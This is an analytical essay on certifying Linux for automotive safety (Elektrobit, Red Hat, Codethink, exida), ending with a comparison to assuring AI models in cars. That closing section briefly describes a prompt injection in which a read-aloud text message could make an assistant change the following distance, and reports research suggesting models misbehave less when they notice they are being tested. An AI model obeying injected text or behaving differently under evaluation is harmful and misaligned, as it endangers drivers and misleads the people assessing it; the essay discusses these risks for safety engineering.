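The designers answer that the safety program and the rest of the system have to deal with such faults. Neukirchner describes the design as an application of established methods for communication and timing, which car engineers already use for networks they do not trust. The sender adds a checksum and a counter to each message so that the receiver can detect damaged, missing or repeated messages. This works for the brake message because the brake controller creates the checksum outside Linux. It does not help with information that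 originates in the kernel, such as the time.

A safety engineer therefore still has to work out, for every service the program uses, what happens if the result is late, missing or wrong, much as Pierce proposed in 2002. The monitor makes this analysis much shorter because the engineer no longer has to consider how each kernel driver might overwrite the program. Schlosser's statement that the product achieves functional safety "without placing any reliance on the Linux kernel" is true only if the program or another part of the system checks everything important that the kernel provides.

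### Stopping safely and continuing to operate

Schlosser distinguishes fail-safe systems, which may stop after a fault, from fail-operational ones, which must still be able to perform an emergency function, at least until the car has parked. The instrument cluster is fail-safe because the driver can still control the car when the screen goes blank. Driver assistance up to Level 2 on the usual scale of driving automation also leaves the driver in charge. From Level 3, the driver does not have to supervise, so the system must be fail-operational.

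Such a system has to detect that Linux has failed, and it also needs something other than Linux to steer and brake until Linux restarts. If the restart took 20 seconds, a car at 130 kilometres per hour would travel about 720 metres in that time.

A kernel can also be too unreliable for this job even if the monitor detects every failure, because Elektrobit's distinction between safety and reliability works only where stopping is safe. If the kernel crashed once in 10,000 hours and a million cars each drove 400 hours a year, the kernel would crash 40,000 times a year. In an instrument cluster, each failure would blank the screen, which the safety goal allows, but in a self-driving car it would stop the computer that steers.

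The designers propose redundancy. Schlosser suggests using several independent channels, or decomposing an ASIL D requirement into two ASIL B requirements. Armbruster adds that small programs can run directly on the hypervisor, without Linux. One of these could stop the car in its lane while Linux restarts.

Such a program would keep running after a Linux crash but not after a failure of the hypervisor or the chip. A driverless car would probably need a second computer with different software, because a second copy of Linux would have the same systematic faults as the first. The monitor would still be useful in that design because it could signal the second computer to take over.

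### What the monitor shares with Linux

Elektrobit's monitor is much better isolated than the in-kernel monitor ELISA drafted, but it shares its processor, memory chips, clock and power supply with Linux. If the clock stops, the monitor stops too, so the carmaker still needs an external watchdog.

Hardware faults can also remove the isolation while the system keeps running. A flipped bit in the hypervisor's tables could make the lamp checker's memory writable for the kernel. Arrighetti and Armbruster leave the handling of such faults to the individual project. A common measure is to run two processor cores in lockstep and compare their results. The Arm Cortex-A78AE, which Schlosser gives as an example of a suitable processor, can do this.

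The hypervisor and the monitor may contain systematic faults of their own. Javaid's list of requirements says that the monitor must be able to change the hypervisor's memory tables, use some of the hardware's system registers and receive exceptions from the virtual machine. A mistake in the monitor could therefore expose the memory it is supposed to protect. Elektrobit defends the design by saying that it developed both parts under the safety standards. The hypervisor also uses a microkernel, a design that keeps the most privileged code small. This defence is reasonable because an assessor can examine a small program with written requirements far more thoroughly than Linux.

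### Kernel updates and the safety case

The main commercial attraction is maintenance. Neukirchner estimates that the kernel gets about 500 security patches a year, which would come to about 7,500 over the maximum 15 years of maintenance that Elektrobit offers. If Linux were part of the safety claim, each patch would need at least an impact analysis, and Elektrobit's *Linux for safety-related applications* (2024) points out that this takes time and money.

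Because the safety claim doesn't cover the kernel, Elektrobit expects kernel updates to need only moderate effort. It argues that even a badly made update would affect reliability but not safety. This is convincing for memory corruption, because the hypervisor's tables protect the program whichever kernel is running. The same approach keeps the special device drivers that carmakers often need out of the assessment.

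The argument has two conditions besides a safe way to stop. First, the monitor has to distinguish legitimate writes from illegitimate ones, even though a new kernel version may write to a program's memory in a new way. If the monitor blocks a legitimate write, the cluster may stop unnecessarily, which is safe, but if its rules allow a harmful write, the update affects safety. Second, the carmaker's own evidence must hold for any kernel. If the safety case for the lamp checker relies on tests showing that Linux 6.6 always delivers the latest picture, the carmaker would have to repeat those tests for Linux 6.12 or add a check to the program.

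The savings are the company's own estimates. At the launch, Elektrobit (2024) promised up to 50 percent faster time to market. Neukirchner's article in Electronic Design instead claims savings of up to 50 percent in development costs over the vehicle's life. Neither source explains its calculation, and it is unclear whether the figures include the cost of the hypervisor, the ASIL B libraries and the redundancy that some functions need.

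### What TÜV Nord assessed

TÜV Nord, a German testing and certification company, gave the design a positive assessment in early March 2024, according to emlix's *Linux for Safety Applications*. The assessment treated the product as a Safety Element out of Context under ISO 26262 at ASIL B, and also covered IEC 61508 at SIL 2. According to Elektrobit, TÜV Nord also concluded that systems built with the product could reach these levels. Each carmaker still has to follow the safety manual and show that its own system is safe.

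The assessment concerned technical feasibility and was not a product certificate. A footnote in Elektrobit's *EB corbos Linux for automotive* calls it a "positive technical assessment feasibility report", and Neukirchner also writes of technical feasibility. The assessor examined a minimum viable product, which the designers say "can be considered a technological demonstrator", while the full version was still in development. A working demonstrator is more than a concept on paper, but it doesn't show that the finished product has all the evidence it needs. Some descriptions overstate the result. Armbruster writes that TÜV Nord "certified" the suitability of systems using the product, and *Elektrobit’s safety-certified Linux OS integrated into Mobileye Drive* (Awan, 2026) applies the word to Linux itself in its headline.

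In October 2024, Elektrobit (2024) announced that another testing company, TÜV SÜD, had certified the base of the hypervisor as an ASIL B Safety Element out of Context. Elektrobit described this as a step towards full compliance for the whole product.

Elektrobit offers developers a free edition for prototyping only. Eclipse S-CORE has integrated a public variant and lists it as QM, because the variant uses a single Linux kernel without the full protection. In February 2025 Neukirchner wrote that carmakers were evaluating the product.

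In March 2026, Elektrobit (2026) announced a demonstration of safety-critical telltales with the chip maker Telechips, using the Qt Safe Renderer. Ahmann's objection to that renderer would apply here unless the cluster also checks what reaches the screen. Elektrobit plans to license its safety technology for use with any version of Linux. In May, Elektrobit (2026) and ETAS introduced a joint software package for driver assistance, which carmakers and suppliers can use for "early production evaluations and pilots".

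The most prominent customer is Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. In February 2026, Elektrobit (2026) announced the integration of its Linux into Mobileye Drive, a Level 4 system that drives without human intervention in a defined area. The announcement still cited only the positive technical assessment and named no production vehicle. Mobileye was testing the system in Europe and North America at the time. A Level 4 car has no driver to take over when Linux stops, so Mobileye must provide the fallback elsewhere in its system.

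## The Red Hat and Codethink assessments, 2024 to 2026

Red Hat and Codethink make safety claims about Linux itself, whereas Elektrobit excludes the kernel from its claim. Red Hat has an ASIL B certificate for a large part of an operating system. Codethink, a software company in Manchester, is seeking ASIL D for far fewer functions and has passed only the first stage of its assessment. Both companies chose to be assessed by exida, a certification company that also sells training and consulting.

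### From a maths library to an operating system

In 2021 Red Hat set out to build the first "continuously certified" Linux for vehicles. A safety certificate normally applies to a fixed version of a product. Under the original plan, Red Hat would update the system throughout its life and exida would keep certifying it. Osier-Mixon, who works at Red Hat, called this a huge task and described three efforts that support it: developing the method openly in ELISA, helping to revise ISO 26262, and developing the code in a public group of the CentOS project.

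In June 2024 Red Hat announced the first certificate, in which exida certified the Linux maths library to ASIL B. The library calculates functions such as sines and logarithms, and is much smaller than a kernel. It was a sensible place to start because mathematics defines the correct results, so a tester doesn't have to guess what the programmer intended.

On 8 January 2025 exida announced a second certificate, covering the subsystems that let ASIL B applications and ordinary QM software share one chip and one operating system. In May 2025 Red Hat announced the main certificate, for Red Hat In-Vehicle Operating System as a Safety Element out of Context at ASIL B. Red Hat planned the full release for the third quarter of that year and has since marketed the system as ready for production. Nissan is developing its next vehicle platform with it.

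On 13 October 2026, Red Hat (2026) announced a collaboration with Ferrous Systems, a company in Berlin, to offer safety-qualified Rust on the system. Rust is a programming language whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that C allows. A supplier could use Rust to write the program that checks the brake warning lamp and avoid many such errors there, but the kernel below it would still be written almost entirely in C.

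### What Red Hat's certificate covers

The certified part of the kernel includes memory management, scheduling, file systems, networking, timers and the device drivers in the kernel source. Outside the kernel, Red Hat lists systemd (which starts and supervises programs), dbus-broker (which passes messages between them), Podman (which runs containers) and a subset of the C library. The product also contains the rest of Red Hat's usual packages, but only ordinary software may use them freely. A compiler plug-in helps restrict safety programs to the certified functions.

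The certificate depends on the hardware. The first chip in its scope was the Renesas R-Car S4, which Renesas sells mainly for communication gateways, so a carmaker would probably need a different chip for an instrument cluster. Red Hat also supports the Qualcomm SA8775, but its product description marks only the Renesas chip as within the safety scope.

CentOS Automotive SIG's *Continuous certification for safety-critical applications* describes the method as an extension of ISO 26262's clause 12, on qualifying existing components, together with ISO/PAS 8926. Red Hat acknowledges that the open-source process does not comply with any safety standard and presents its own work as a supplement to that process. It uses part 6 of ISO 26262 as its assessment framework.

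Red Hat took the kernel's requirements from the Linux manual pages. In *It's raining Linux certifications*, Jones (2025) thought the company had done a lot of work but was still looking for a way to trace these requirements to tests. He was relying on a recorded talk, so Red Hat may have made more progress before exida issued the certificate. Jones also noticed that the assessment report lists the kernel's own documentation among its inputs but never refers to it in the text.

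A reader of Shape of Code who was developing a product of about 10,000 lines under IEC 61508 called an ASIL B Linux "a joke". He asked how Red Hat had applied strict coding rules to a kernel or tested every part of it, but admitted that he had no evidence of any shortcut. Jones answered that companies start at the lower levels and that competition should then raise the quality of the work. This explains why a first certificate might be modest, but not how Red Hat tested the kernel. Red Hat builds a special version of its kernel to measure code coverage, but its product pages give no coverage figure.

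#### What the carmaker must do

The full list of assumptions of use is in the safety guidance that Red Hat gives its customers. The main duties also appear in its public descriptions:

- The carmaker must assemble its system from Red Hat's signed packages. It may not compile the operating system itself.
- It must build all safety-critical programs on the system with the qualified compiler.
- Only validated packages may go into the partitions for ASIL software, and the carmaker has to check anything it adds.
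- A supplier that provides a kernel driver from outside the Linux source must certify it to ASIL B or higher.
- The design includes an external hardware watchdog that meets ASIL B.
- The carmaker remains responsible for certifying its own use of the system in the car.

The first duty takes away one of the usual freedoms of open-source software. A carmaker can read and change the source, but the certificate does not cover a kernel that the carmaker has compiled from it. The certificate also does not cover AutoSD, the free public version, which developers can use for prototypes.

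### Separation inside one kernel

Red Hat's most ambitious claim is that ordinary software can run on the same kernel as the lamp checker without endangering it. Red Hat puts that software in a container, the QM partition, with a restricted view of the file system. Linux represents devices as files, so a navigation program in the container can't open the watchdog if the watchdog's file is missing from that view.

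This works against a misbehaving program but not against a stray write by a sound driver, because the driver runs in the kernel that the container and the lamp checker share. To address this, Red Hat divides the kernel code into two parts. The code that ASIL B applications use, or that keeps the partitions apart, must meet ASIL B. For the remaining code, Red Hat has to show that it doesn't interfere.

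Red Hat first removes as much of the remaining code as it can. It also turns on runtime checks that detect some kinds of memory corruption, and injects faults to confirm that these checks work. Then it tests for three kinds of interference.

| Interference | Test |
|---|---|
| With memory | A fuzzing tool sends unusual system calls from the ordinary side to a kernel with KASAN, a detector of invalid memory accesses |
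| With timing | Engineers measure delays in safety programs while the Linux Test Project's system call tests run on the ordinary side |
| With other resources | Engineers put the ordinary side under stress and confirm that the resources reserved for safety functions remain isolated |

The memory test can miss the case that matters for the lamp. KASAN normally reports an access to memory that no program has reserved or that a program has already given back. If the sound driver's wrong pointer leads into the lamp checker's reference picture, that memory is properly reserved, so KASAN may report nothing. The same mistake will often hit forbidden memory in another run, so a long campaign has a fair chance of finding it. In its description, Red Hat does not state how long the campaign ran or how it set the criteria for passing.

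Tests of this kind give evidence that interference is rare. Elektrobit's hypervisor would block the write even if every test had missed the bug, but it adds a layer of software. Red Hat's diagrams also include a hypervisor when a car needs ASIL D functions. According to the CentOS Automotive SIG, those functions run on another operating system in a separate virtual machine.

### Codethink's claims and scores

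Codethink wants a safety argument engineers can update as the software changes. Its Trustable Software Framework (TSF), now an open-source project at the non-profit Eclipse Foundation, is based on the view that nobody can fully specify or test complex software on a modern processor. The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Trustable Software Framework (TSF)* therefore recommends making specific promises for a specific use, measuring how often the software breaks them, and preparing for when it does.

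The framework groups the evidence under six headings, which it calls tenets:

- **Provenance:** where the software came from and who produced it.
- **Construction:** how to build and install it so that someone else gets the same result.
- **Changes:** how to update it without breaking anything.
- **Expectations:** what it must do and must not do.
- **Results:** what it does in tests.
- **Confidence:** how sure the project is of all this, and why.

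Engineers write each claim as a statement that could be true or false, and link it to the more detailed statements that support it. The links end at items such as test results and design documents. They form a graph without loops, so a claim can't end up supporting itself. Engineers keep the files in Git with the source code.

Each piece of evidence gets a score between 0 and 1, either from an automatic check or from an expert who estimates how likely the statement is to be true. The Eclipse Foundation's *The Trustable Score* calls for calibrated experts, meaning that, for example, about 80 percent of the statements they rate at 80 percent should turn out to be true. The software then calculates the score of every higher claim as a weighted sum of the scores below it, counting unreviewed statements as zero. Codethink's *Trustable Software Framework* (2025) compares the overall result to a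 credit score.

The weighted sum can hide a serious weakness. If a claim rests on four equally weighted statements, three scored 0.95 and one scored 0.2, it gets 0.76. But if the claim requires all four to be true, and they are independent, its probability is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.2, or about 0.17. An assessor should look at the lowest scores in the graph rather than rely on the total. The project describes the calculation as work in progress.

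Sherwood (2025), Codethink's chairman, is too generous in likening the score to a confidence interval, because a confidence interval comes from a statistical model of repeated measurements, while this score mixes measurements with people's opinions. Calibration is also hard for safety claims, because an expert who underestimates a fault that occurs once in a thousand years of driving may never find out.

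### One claim down to its evidence

Codethink tested the method on its own operating system, Codethink Trustable Reproducible Linux (CTRL OS). The company claims, among other things, that the system provides a mechanism for scheduling critical processes in real time. In an instrument cluster, this would mean that the lamp checker gets processor time when it needs it.

The mechanism is an existing kernel feature called SCHED_DEADLINE. A program specifies how often it must run, how much processor time it needs each time and how soon it must finish. The lamp checker might need 2 milliseconds of processor time in every 50, and have to finish within 10 milliseconds of the start of each period. The kernel always runs the waiting program with the earliest deadline. It refuses a new program's request if granting it would make it impossible to meet the requests already accepted.

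To test whether the feature works as described, Codethink wrote a program called rusty-worker, which uses it to request processor time, does some work and reports how long and how often it ran. Codethink (2026) points out that the reports have a weakness because the program times itself with the same clock that the scheduler uses. If that clock ran 20 percent slow, a period reported as 50 milliseconds would really last 62.5.

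So Codethink added a second clock, a small microcontroller that times the signals rusty-worker sends through a serial cable when it starts and finishes its work. Codethink reports that on a test computer with a Rockchip RK3588 processor, the two sets of measurements agreed to within 10 microseconds. In both sets, most runs took about 710 microseconds, and runs interrupted by another program took about 780. Codethink analyses these measurements every week, and automatic checks turn them into scores for the claim.

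This careful work gives good reason to trust the millions of timings that Codethink has collected on the same hardware without the second clock. The agreement between the clocks shows that the measurements are accurate, but it does not show that the scheduler never misses a deadline, and Codethink's article gives no count of missed deadlines. The test computer is not an automotive one, so a carmaker would have to repeat the tests on its own board.

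Codethink refers to many thousands of hours of testing, but even a failure-free record of that length would fall far short of demonstrating SIL 3. If the system ran for 10,000 hours without a failure, its failure rate would be below 3 / 10,000, or 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, with 95 percent confidence. SIL 3 requires fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, a limit 3,000 times lower. If this record were the only evidence of the failure rate, something else would have to catch at least 99.97 percent of failures before they became dangerous.

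### What fault injection found

For that job, Codethink uses its Safety Monitor, a program on CTRL OS that checks the critical programs, and a watchdog outside the computer. The monitor signals the watchdog every 100 milliseconds as long as every critical program reports on time with values within their limits. If the signals stop, the watchdog brings the system to a safe state.

The monitor must therefore stop signalling whenever something is wrong. Codethink checks this with RAFIA, the cycle of hazard analysis, fault injection and automated testing that Albertella had presented to ELISA. The engineers turn the constraints from the hazard analysis into statements in the TSF graph, write a test for each, and use the test results to correct the analysis.

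In a case study, Codethink examines one such constraint, which requires the monitor to stop signalling if a critical program stops reporting. The test used a mock program that deliberately stopped reporting. The engineers had set a timeout of 135 seconds, but over about 500 runs a week the monitor reacted after an average of 117 seconds. It had kept old reports in a buffer when the program restarted, and counted the timeout from the last of those. Reacting 18 seconds early is on the safe side, but it made the monitor's behaviour unpredictable, and its developers corrected it.

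While reading the logs, the engineers noticed a message about a "pause". By default, any program could make the monitor stop checking for reports from any other program. A faulty navigation program could in principle have paused monitoring of the lamp checker, which could then have stopped working without the watchdog detecting it. The original hazard analysis didn't include this possibility, so Codethink added it and asked for a change to keep the pause function off unless an integrator enables it.

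The pause function had worked as its programmers intended, so it was not a fault in the usual sense. Eclipse Foundation's *Misbehaviours* explains that RAFIA looks for unintended and unspecified behaviour as well as violations of the specification, and this example supports that choice. The example is also slightly uncomfortable, because the pause function did not cause the tests to fail. Someone happened to see a line in a log while looking for a different, harmless problem.

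### What exida assessed in CTRL OS

On 18 April 2025 exida completed its first report on CTRL OS. According to *Results of the IEC 61508 Baseline Safety Case Functional Safety Assessment* (Moore, 2025), exida's assessors, Alexander Eggerer and Jonathan Moore, met Codethink's teams three times between August 2023 and February 2025. They examined the safety case, the safety concept, the hazard analyses and the development process, using a snapshot of the documentation from 12 February 2025.

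The scope lists four safety features.

| Safety feature | Use in an instrument cluster |
|---|---|
| Real-time scheduling of critical processes | The lamp checker runs on time |
| Detection of time budget violations | The system notices that the checker has used more processor time than planned |
| Detection of deadline violations | The system notices that the checker has finished late |
| Termination of processes | The system can stop a program |

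All four features concern timing or stopping. None guarantees that the kernel will not interfere with the lamp checker's memory, the problem that ELISA, Elektrobit and Red Hat worked on. Codethink's documentation includes test specifications for isolation, but isolation is not one of the features. A cluster could meet all four and still fail to show the lamp if its reference picture had been changed by mistake.

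Moore concludes that Codethink's process meets the relevant requirements of IEC 61508 at SIL 3. Codethink replaces the V-model with a continuous cycle in which every change must be reviewed and pass automated tests. Up to three groups review the code: its original maintainers, the maintainers of the software collection from which Codethink takes it, and Codethink itself. These are strengths, and Codethink also lets outsiders follow more of its development than most commercial suppliers do.

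The report covers the product in much less detail. Moore found the test plans sufficient but added, "Specific test results and scores have not been assessed." The report describes hardware and software versions as not relevant at this stage, so its conclusion does not apply to any particular kernel. The report's answer to weaknesses in the C library is that the library's specification has hardly changed since the 1980s. A stable specification makes a library easier to test, but it is not evidence that the code meets the specification.

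A first-stage assessment is meant to check whether the plan would lead to an acceptable result, so none of this is a failing. Moore states that Codethink must complete the process and submit a final safety case to ensure that CTRL OS is capable of use at SIL 3 and ASIL D. The pause function shows why this second stage is necessary. Codethink found it in test logs, and an assessor who had read only the plans and the hazard analysis would have been unlikely to notice it.

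#### An "ASIL D Linux"

The public announcements were more definite. In May 2025 Codethink (2025) wrote that exida had validated its argument for using CTRL OS in systems "up to SIL 3 / ASIL D". exida, the assessor, repeated the text on its own website under the title *Codethink Announces World’s First Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-Based OS* (2025). The word "baseline" in that headline indicated a first stage. In the trade press, Joosting's *Safety assessment confirms Linux-based OS to SIL 3 and ASIL D* dropped the word and presented the approval of a plan as confirmation of the operating system.

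Safety engineers soon asked what the claim meant. Ladkin, who had already doubted the value of general certificates for operating systems, pointed out that under IEC 61508 only a safety function has a SIL. Software that helps perform the function has a *systematic capability*, a measure of how well its development guards against systematic faults. CTRL OS is not tied to a safety function, so Ladkin could not tell what it was suitable for.

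Sherwood replied that, as he understood it, exida regarded CTRL OS as "a safety mechanism with very high diagnostic coverage". Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that a mechanism detects. This description better explains the four features, most of which detect or react to problems, and it fits the calculation above, which relies mostly on detection. But exida's report contains no figure for the coverage.

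Ladkin's position may be a little too strict. IEC 61508 allows a supplier to state a systematic capability for a component, provided the supplier specifies the component's function and conditions of use. The four features could serve as such functions. But a supplier choosing between CTRL OS and writing its own software still needs to know which option costs less and which makes the product better, and Ladkin said that Sherwood's reply answered neither question.

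In the same exchange with Ladkin, Derek Jones found exida's report "somewhat impenetrable" and thought its reports on flowmeters and similar devices were no better. Ladkin thought the device reports were clear, because they state that a particular device is suitable for a function with particular safety requirements.

#### Progress since the first report

In October 2025 Codethink (2025) announced another positive assessment by exida, this time of the framework rather than CTRL OS. The assessors concluded that the framework meets the expectations of IEC 61508 at SIL 3, in many cases exceeding them, and that organisations which follow its reference model can be confident of meeting the requirements for a successful assessment. This is useful for other companies that want to adopt the method. Because a good method can still produce a poor result, the assessment doesn't bring CTRL OS closer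 to a final safety case.

Codethink has also written a document mapping the framework to Route 3S, the IEC 61508 route for existing software that SIL2LinuxMP had tried. In March 2026 Codethink (2026) released an early version and said it would give the full mapping to the Eclipse project after a successful assessment of CTRL OS. That assessment was therefore still pending almost a year after the headlines.

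### Keeping a certificate through updates

Red Hat starts from kernel version 5.14, from 2021, and adds selected changes from later versions, while Codethink's CTRL OS follows the latest kernel. Red Hat's approach keeps its product close to what exida has already assessed, but only Red Hat and related projects maintain the resulting kernel. Codethink gets every fix as soon as the kernel developers release it, along with thousands of other changes.

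Before each release, Red Hat repeats its verification on every reference chip. The CentOS Automotive SIG explains that the company has automated many of the steps and expects recertification to take a fraction of the usual time. In October 2025, Red Hat (2025) described recertification as part of its normal development process. Red Hat does not say in these descriptions how many days an urgent security fix takes. The carmaker must also assess how each update affects its own safety case.

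In CTRL OS, a change to the software or its build system flags the statements in the graph that depend on what changed. A developer confirms that each one still holds and marks it as reviewed, and a safety expert signs off on changes that affect safety. Then the automated tests run again. This process makes statements hard to overlook, but a hurried developer can still confirm one without much thought, and a kernel that changes every few weeks will produce many to confirm.

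Under the rules in Moore's report, modified versions of CTRL OS need no new assessment if Codethink follows its own modification process, which exida will check from time to time in surveillance audits. The rule is practical, because no assessor could examine every kernel update, but it also covers major changes. In 2023, for example, the kernel developers replaced Linux's default scheduling algorithm, and a system that follows the latest kernel would have received that change with an ordinary update. Codethink would have had to find out through its own reviews and tests whether the change affected the lamp checker.

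With these rules in place, the two products compare as follows.

| | Red Hat In-Vehicle Operating System | CTRL OS |
|---|---|---|
| Level | ASIL B, certified in May 2025 | SIL 3 and ASIL D as the aim; first stage passed in April 2025 |
| Object assessed | Selected parts of the kernel and other system software on a named chip, including the separation of ASIL B and QM software | The development process and the plans for four safety features, with no fixed version or hardware |
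| Assessor | exida | exida |
| Public evidence | Certificate, assessment report, general descriptions of the tests, source code of the uncertified AutoSD | Assessment report, source code of the framework and the Safety Monitor, articles on individual tests |
| Left to the integrator | Use signed packages, certified functions and the qualified compiler; certify outside drivers; provide a watchdog; make the safety case for the car | Meet the assumptions of use; provide a watchdog; protect against faults outside the four features; make the safety case for the car |

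The level in the first row does not reliably show which product is further along. For a warning lamp at ASIL B, a carmaker can start from Red Hat's certificate today if it accepts the argument about separation inside the kernel. Codethink is aiming for a higher level with CTRL OS but promises much less, and the assessor has not yet made a final judgement on those promises.

### An adviser that also certifies

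In both cases the public depends heavily on exida's judgement, because it can't see most of the evidence. Sherwood (2025), in *It's raining Linux certifications*, pointed other engineers to Red Hat's certificate and assessment report on exida's website. Such a report lists the documents the assessors examined, but readers can't open them. For CTRL OS, outsiders can study the monitor's code, read how the scheduling tests work, and get the report on the framework by filling in a form. But exida's report omits the overall score and the number of missed deadlines, which would be more informative.

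The independence of that judgement is also open to question. exida certified a product whose safety approach it had helped Red Hat develop. The assessment plan for CTRL OS is in a document titled "Certification and Advisory Services". Moore, who wrote the report on CTRL OS, appears in both companies' press releases. In one, he attributed some of the opposition to open-source software in safety to "vested interests". In another, he praised Red Hat's kernel maintainers for completing exida's own safety qualification.

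exida's answer is its accreditation by ANAB, an American body that checks certification companies. Moore called this accreditation the one widely regarded as the toughest in the world. The relevant standard, ISO/IEC 17065, requires a certifier to manage threats to its impartiality and does not let it act as a consultant on products that it certifies. It may explain what a safety standard requires and why a piece of evidence falls short. Nothing in the published documents shows that exida crossed this line. With a new method, however, the line is hard to draw, since an assessor who explains over several years what it would accept has helped to shape the method.

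Some closeness between exida and the companies it assessed was probably unavoidable. Nobody had certified a Linux kernel in this way before, so a company had good reason to ask an assessor what kind of evidence was needed before spending years producing it. Accreditation also provides some assurance, because outside auditors examine exida's procedures and the competence of its staff. But the auditors don't reassess exida's conclusions that Red Hat's kernel prevents a faulty driver from interfering with safety software, or that Codethink's process is good enough for SIL 3.

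A carmaker can check more than the public can. It can make access to the test results a condition of the contract and hire a second assessor, who had no part in developing the method, to examine the most doubtful claims. For Red Hat's system, those would be the fuzzing results and the analysis of the kernel code that ASIL B programs do not use. Researchers without a contract could at least fuzz AutoSD themselves. AutoSD is not the certified product, but if they found a bug that let ordinary software overwrite a safety program, that would be a good reason to look for the same bug in the certified kernel.

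## How far the Linux case resembles assuring general-purpose AI models

Carmakers have begun to use another kind of large, ready-made software, general-purpose AI models. The best known are large language models such as GPT and Claude, which learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write programs or turn a spoken request into a command. A carmaker that builds one into a car has a problem much like the one Linux poses. The comparison rests on four premises:

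1. Linux and a general-purpose model are both too large for anyone to check completely.
2. The developers of both worked without requirements for the carmaker's particular use.
3. Other companies build both into products that the developers do not know.
4. Both change so often that evidence about one version soon goes out of date.

If all four hold, the carmaker needs evidence about what the software does and about the system around it, in addition to knowing how the developers worked.

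### Who has drawn the comparison

Hardly any published work compares Linux itself with AI models, but a few papers come close. In *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (2021), Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues note that many embedded devices run on open-source operating systems. For such "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP), the medical software standard IEC 62304 requires the manufacturer to specify what the software has to do, analyse its risks and keep checking the faults that its maintainers publish. Stirbu and colleagues propose that manufacturers treat a machine learning model from another company the same way, and that the model's developer also describe the input data, the design of the algorithm and the output decisions.

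*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares the safety work of AI developers with traditional safety engineering. It calls the analysis of a Safety Element out of Context "similar in concept to evals", the tests AI developers run to find out what a model can do. It warns that the analysis is difficult because the supplier has to consider every way customers might use the component. Its example is an electric motor that might drive one wheel or a whole axle, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

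In February 2025, a mailing list discussion of a talk by Sherwood on open-source software and safety turned to AI. In *Road to Damascus moment in Functional safety engineering*, Chambers (2025) called AI an "inflection point" for safety engineering and objected that no prescribed measures exist for the safety integrity of a language model. Jones (2025) replied under the same title, "The same can be said about humans." That is true, since nobody can write a specification for a driver either. But unlike a driver's bad habits, which affect one car, a weakness in a model affects every car that uses it.

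### Reading the code and reading the model

An engineer who wants to know what Linux does when a timer expires can read the source file. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted, and the engineer can't look up in any of them what happens when a driver asks for more distance to the car ahead. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) already pointed out that learned components break the V-model's assumption that someone can fully specify what each component does. The examples a component learns from are always incomplete.

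Researchers can partly trace how a model reaches an answer, however. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Internal features for Texas became active first and led to Austin. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. The method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

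Even a full explanation of how a model produced one answer doesn't show how it will respond to every possible sentence. Linux has a milder form of this problem. Although anyone can read all of its code, ELISA could not list all the ways one part of the kernel can interfere with another. Linux and AI models differ more in how their faults are corrected. A Linux developer can usually correct a fault by changing a few lines, and Git records who wrote the old ones and why. A model's developer normally has to train the model further or put a filter around it, and no record links a weight to a person's decision.

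### Leaving things out and keeping them apart

A carmaker can leave most of the Linux source out of its build, but it can't leave out a language model's ability to write poems, give medical advice or explain how to pick a lock. The model's developer can train it to refuse some requests, and the carmaker can add a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before the conversation. Both measures make unwanted behaviour less likely, but neither removes the ability. A smaller model trained for the car would have fewer abilities, but nobody could list the ones it lacked.

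Hardware can also separate programs on Linux, and Elektrobit's hypervisor protects a program from the kernel itself. A model has no comparable barrier between instructions and data. It processes the carmaker's system prompt, the driver's words and a text message that the assistant is reading aloud together as one input. If the message contains "set the shortest following distance", the model may treat it as a command.

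A designer can still separate these tasks outside the model. One copy of the model could read messages aloud without access to the car's settings, while another handles commands without receiving the messages. This is much like running two virtual machines. The separation does not protect against weaknesses that both copies share. McDermid and colleagues raise this concern about using one AI model to guard another, since even two different models may have similar limitations if they were trained on the same data.

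### New versions and misleading tests

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aircraft software, which stays fixed after certification, with AI systems, which keep changing through retraining, new data and new tools. The company that operates an AI system does not control all of these updates. This is a danger if the assistant runs on a provider's server, but a model stored in the car changes only when the carmaker replaces it.

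When the carmaker does replace the model, the change is harder to check than a Linux update. Mc Guire estimates that only about 9 percent of the fixes in a Linux update affect a small configuration. An engineer can read each of those fixes, but retraining can change every weight in a model. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that even training on seemingly harmless data can have unintended effects. The carmaker therefore can't limit its tests to the behaviour the developer meant to change.

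Testing also relies on the assumption that software behaves the same way outside the tests. Conventional software can violate this assumption too. For years, the engine software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during those tests. But engineers had programmed this behaviour, and investigators could find it in the code.

A model may learn to behave differently in tests even if nobody intends it to. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method had cut covert misbehaviour in their tests from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. They also found that models misbehaved less when their written reasoning mentioned that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use. A carmaker can address this by recording inputs from real drives and using them in tests, which gives the model fewer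 clues that it is being tested.

### A voice assistant that changes driving settings

Suppose a carmaker buys a general-purpose model for its voice assistant. The driver can ask it for directions or music, but also to change the gap that the cruise control keeps to the car ahead. Speech recognition turns the request into text, the model turns the text into a command, and the car carries it out.

Feakins and colleagues, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, tested a similar system. They used Talk2Drive, open-source software that turns spoken requests into driving commands, with four language models. They gave each model 30 spoken requests for motorways, intersections and parking. The table gives the time from spoken request to driving command.

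| Model | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | over 17 s | 105 s |

At 120 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 100 metres in 3.1 seconds and 3.5 kilometres in 105 seconds. Newer models have replaced all four, and a small model in the car might respond faster than one on a server. But these delays rule out this design for urgent steering or braking.

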